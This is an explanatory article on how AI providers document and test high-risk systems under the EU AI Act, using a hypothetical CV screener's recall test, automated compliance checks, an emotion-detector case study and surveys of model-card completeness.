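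Programmers use version control software that keeps earlier versions of a file and records who changed it. AESIA suggests using it for test data in text form. A provider can also store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash, so an inspector can check whether a file is the one the provider tested.

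According to AESIA, each test record should contain at least the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and the signatures of those responsible. Buscemi and colleagues add logs that reveal tampering. The log should include every run, because otherwise a provider could repeat a test until the system passes and report only that run. Suppose the screener's true recall for group B is 70%, below the 75% minimum. In a test with 30 qualified people from group B, it would pass by luck about 28% of the time. If the provider tried three fresh samples of that size, the screener would have a 63% chance of passing at least once.

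Here is what the entry for the screener's recall might look like, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recommends applicants for interviews for office jobs; a recruiter decides |
| Risk | The screener overlooks qualified people, especially in group B |
| Claim | It recommends at least 75% of qualified applicants, overall and in each group |
| Reason for recall | An overlooked applicant loses the chance of a job; a wrong recommendation costs one interview |
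| Reason for 75% | Experienced recruiters found 75% of qualified applicants in an earlier trial |
| Rule for passing | Each measured figure must reach 75%; the report also gives 95% intervals |
| Test data | Set 4: 1,000 applications for office jobs, judged by a panel of recruiters and never used in development |
| System | Screener 2.3, with fixed versions of the language model, instructions and text extraction, and a fixed cut-off |
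| Dates | Plan signed on 1 March 2027; test run on 15 March 2027 |
| Overall result | 160 of 200, or 80% (74% to 86%) |
| Result for group A | 139 of 170, or 82% (75% to 87%) |
| Result for group B | 21 of 30, or 70% (52% to 83%) |
| Outcome | Failed, because of group B |
| Known limits | Few qualified people in group B; no warehouse or nursing jobs; the panel may have made mistakes |
| Action | No release; developers examine the nine people missed in group B and collect new applications for the next test |
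| Events that require a new test | Any change to the system as listed above, or more than 20 changed decisions in the monthly run of the same 1,000 CVs |
| Signatures | Head of testing and product manager |

The developers will use the nine missed people to improve the screener, so the provider needs new applications for an independent test of the improved version. Testing 100 qualified people from group B instead of 30 would also reduce the chance that a screener with a true recall of 70% passes by luck, from 28% to about 16%. Finding 100 qualified people would take roughly 670 applicants from that group.

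The entry on known limits is useful only if it is specific. Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to software that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. As an example of a limit to put in the dataset record, they note that the dataset contains few examples of rare timing-based attacks. An engineer who reads this could, for instance, add another safeguard against such attacks, whereas a warning that the software "may not detect all threats", though just as true, would not show where a safeguard is needed.

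A signature gives an authority a named person to question and gives that person a reason to read the report before signing, though it doesn't make the results more accurate.

### When to test again

A change meant to make software faster can also affect its accuracy. AESIA describes an insurer and a bank that ask for their promotion software to run faster. The provider updates several libraries and reorganises the calculations to run in parallel. It then fills in an update sheet with the date, the new version, the reason for the change and the sections of the technical documentation it has revised. AESIA also recommends comparing test results from before and after each update, including the computing resources used. This comparison could show the provider whether the software now recommends different people before customers notice.

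Changes that nobody plans need triggers as well. For systems built on language models, Paul and Nandy propose watching five signals:

- The pattern of the system's outputs shifts.
- Somebody changes the collection of documents that the system searches.
- Somebody edits the instructions.
- Developers replace an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model to a task.
- Monthly tests reveal a new ability.

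The response depends on the signal. Some signals trigger an automatic robustness test within four hours, others also require people to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new ability leads to a full reassessment. The researchers chose these times themselves. A CV screener that runs once a week could probably wait longer, while a system that gives medical advice all day might need to stop at once.

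A monitoring plan also needs to specify who acts on the results. AESIA wants the file to state the minimum acceptable values for accuracy and robustness and, if the provider can't guarantee them, how it will notify users that the system may stop. Without such a plan, monthly reports could show recall falling for half a year while everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

To keep its documentation readable for ten years, a start-up in AESIA's example stores it in a wiki that keeps old versions, copies the backups to a cloud service and leaves the access details with a notary. But if the screener depends on another company's language model and that company withdraws it, nobody can run the original test again. The provider should also keep the score and recommendation for each test application, as far as data protection law allows, so that an inspector could at least recalculate the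 totals.

### Running the requirements as automated checks

Software companies routinely run automatic tests before they release a new version. Paul and Nandy apply the same method to the AI Act, with 43 checks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. The checks cover data sources, risks, robustness, bias in outputs, human oversight and logging. Each result goes into a store of evidence under the relevant article of the Act, and a failure can block the release.

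The difficulty is that a computer needs a number and the Act asks for an "appropriate" level. For robustness, Paul and Nandy propose this rule:

minimum = the higher of (floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerated drop)

The claimed baseline is the level the provider reported in its technical documentation. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, when one exists, a harmonised standard. The provider records all three inputs and their sources.

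The rule would work for recall too. If the provider claims 80%, tolerates a drop of three points and has a floor of 75%, a new version must reach 77%. This stops a provider from advertising 80% recall while selling a version that reaches only 76%. An inspector can dispute each of the three inputs separately.

A provider can still weaken the rule. If it claims a recall of only 76%, the minimum falls to the floor of 75%. If it replaces the baseline after each release, recall can fall from 80% to 77% and then to 75% without failing a check. Applicants therefore depend on the floor for protection, but recruitment has no accepted floor for recall, so the provider would have to choose that as well.

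Chance can also cause false alarms. If a screener's true recall stays at 80%, its measured recall on a fresh test set with 200 qualified people would fall below 77% about one time in eight. Using the same test set every time avoids these false alarms but encourages developers to tune the screener to it. A provider could use a fixed set for routine checks and a fresh one before major releases.

Paul and Nandy tried their checks on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and answers 12,000 questions a day. A manual audit by lawyers and engineers had taken 72 hours and confirmed eight problems. The automated checks found the same eight in 18 hours of work, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures. The problems included staff reading only 50 answers a day and a rise in the rate of invented facts from 3.2% to 7.1% after three updates to the document collection.

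The saving looks plausible, but the researchers were testing their own tool, and on only two systems. They compared its results with the manual audit's findings, so the comparison would not show a problem that both methods missed. A company also has to write the checks and keep them up to date. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what compliance with the Act will cost a typical provider.

Even with automated checks, people have to make the hardest judgements. A program can confirm that recall exceeds 75%, but not that 75% is fair to applicants or that the panel correctly judged who was qualified. Paul and Nandy's software checks whether the supplier of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, which is much easier than checking whether the summary is true. Paul and Nandy leave out quality management, registration and the question of whether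 a system is high-risk, and they warn that passing shows only that a system meets the programmed criteria.

### An emotion detector that looked better on paper

Autischer and colleagues show what a document review can miss. The system they studied was part of an art installation in which a camera reads viewers' faces and a film's plot changes with their expressions. The available documentation included code, articles and a TED talk. The developers had abandoned the original software, so the researchers rebuilt it as closely as they could and worked through the Fraunhofer catalogue's questions on reliability and fairness.

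The rebuilt system had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, well above the 25% or so expected from guessing. But technical tests showed that its average confidence in its answers, which can't be seen from the accuracy figure, was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that would mean it had no preference.

The researchers concluded that the system wasn't dependable, which may be too harsh. A model that is right twice as often as its confidence implies is underconfident, and rescaling the scores might fix this without changing any answers. Still, a museum that used the original scores to decide when to ignore the system would have ignored it almost every time.

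The data had no information on age, sex or ethnic origin, so the researchers could not compare groups. They used software to guess these characteristics from the faces, added a third collection of images and trained a much larger model. The new version was right 68% of the time (70% for women and 66% for men), above their 60% minimum. Its average confidence rose to 79%, which suggests it may now be somewhat overconfident. The two versions were tested on different mixtures of images, so the gain in accuracy may not come entirely from the better model.

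For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 46%, well below the 60% minimum for the system as a whole. The researchers did not fix this because they couldn't find more training images and older people were not the main audience. They reported the gap and said it would need to be fixed for other uses. The system would have failed if its minimum had applied to every age group, as the minimum in the CV screener's entry applies to both groups.

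Autischer and colleagues also assessed their own work, and they note that an independent assessor would have provided additional validation. The assessment still led them to collect data and run tests that had not seemed necessary from the original documentation.

### How complete real documentation is

Most evidence on the quality of AI documentation comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Few developers there have a legal duty to document anything, so this evidence doesn't predict what providers will put in their files under the AI Act. It still matters because companies build products on these models.

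Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards that were on the site in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limits and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limits and 47% had one on evaluation. The evaluation sections tended to give a single result for the whole test set, without separate results for groups.

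By 2025 about two-thirds of the models on the site had a card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a program to turn the published information into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its developers say about it. The results suggest that little has improved:

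| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limits | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| Any text in the description field | Over 99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Several other fields, including intended use, were empty for every model. Developers can't be solely to blame, since Liang and colleagues had found many cards that described what a model was for. The program probably failed to extract some of the information, as Erfan and colleagues acknowledge it might. An automated compliance check that tested only whether the description field contained text would pass nearly every model.

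*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 model cards it examined, although over 80% had nothing on how to interpret the model's decisions. Three years of progress alone cannot explain the gap between 15% and 90% for evaluation. A sample of 100 cards can easily over-represent well-documented models, and counting any mention of a metric gives a higher figure than counting only separate evaluation sections.

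Large developers face more scrutiny but don't always disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, such as the sources of training data and the results of risk tests. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

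Part of this fall comes from changes to the index itself. It covered some companies for the first time, and several criteria became stricter, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

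Most of the companies published plenty of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't judge how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

### Objections to relying on the file

Critics often object that companies will choose tests they expect to pass. A dated plan, a complete log and the duty to justify each metric make this harder, but a provider can still run private trials before it writes the plan, or leave an awkward risk off the list. The best protection is a test on data the provider has never seen. Market surveillance authorities could commission one, since they can already have a high-risk system tested when the documentation isn't enough. They would need their own job applications and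 recruiters, which few are likely to have at first.

Another worry is that paperwork will replace safety work. Of the 66 verification activities that Buscemi and colleagues list, 13 are tests and 53 are controls, so a company could complete most of the list without measuring anything. Good documentation also doesn't guarantee a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that a manual inspection of 500 model cards found only a weak link between fuller documentation and better performance.

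Controls are still necessary, because a recall of 80% means little if nobody knows which version of the system achieved it. And in the emotion experiment, filling in the catalogue led the researchers to discover that they had no data on age or ethnic origin. An inspector can discourage empty paperwork by choosing one figure from the file and asking the provider to reproduce it. A provider that has lost track of its versions or test data will struggle to do this, even if the file is well presented.

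Writing the documentation need not take much time away from testing. When a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, each took about 40 minutes. Producing the evidence takes far longer. If three recruiters each spend three minutes on every one of 1,000 applications, they need 150 hours to create the reference answers for one test set. A company that wants to save money will be tempted to cut those hours but still produce the document.

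The people a system affects can't see most of the file. Providers have good reasons to withhold some of it, since a full description of how the screener scores CVs would reveal trade secrets and help applicants game it. But publishing recall for each group, with the date and size of the test, would give a rejected applicant useful information without revealing much. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, tend to be more open than those that sell to consumers.

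Outside assessors could read the file on the public's behalf, but they usually depend on the company they assess. A provider that needs a notified body chooses one and pays it, and an employer in New York does the same with its bias auditor. An assessor known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. Access is also limited. Wan and colleagues found that only some developers let outsiders test their models before release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public version.

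Supporters of this system reply that assessors have a reputation to protect, and that national authorities can withdraw a notified body's status if it does poor work. This should deter the worst failures, but an authority may not notice an assessor that is only somewhat lenient with its clients. Legislators could have the authority choose the assessor and pay it from a fee shared by all providers. Even without that reform, assessors could publish who paid them, which data and versions they saw, and what they requested but did not receive.
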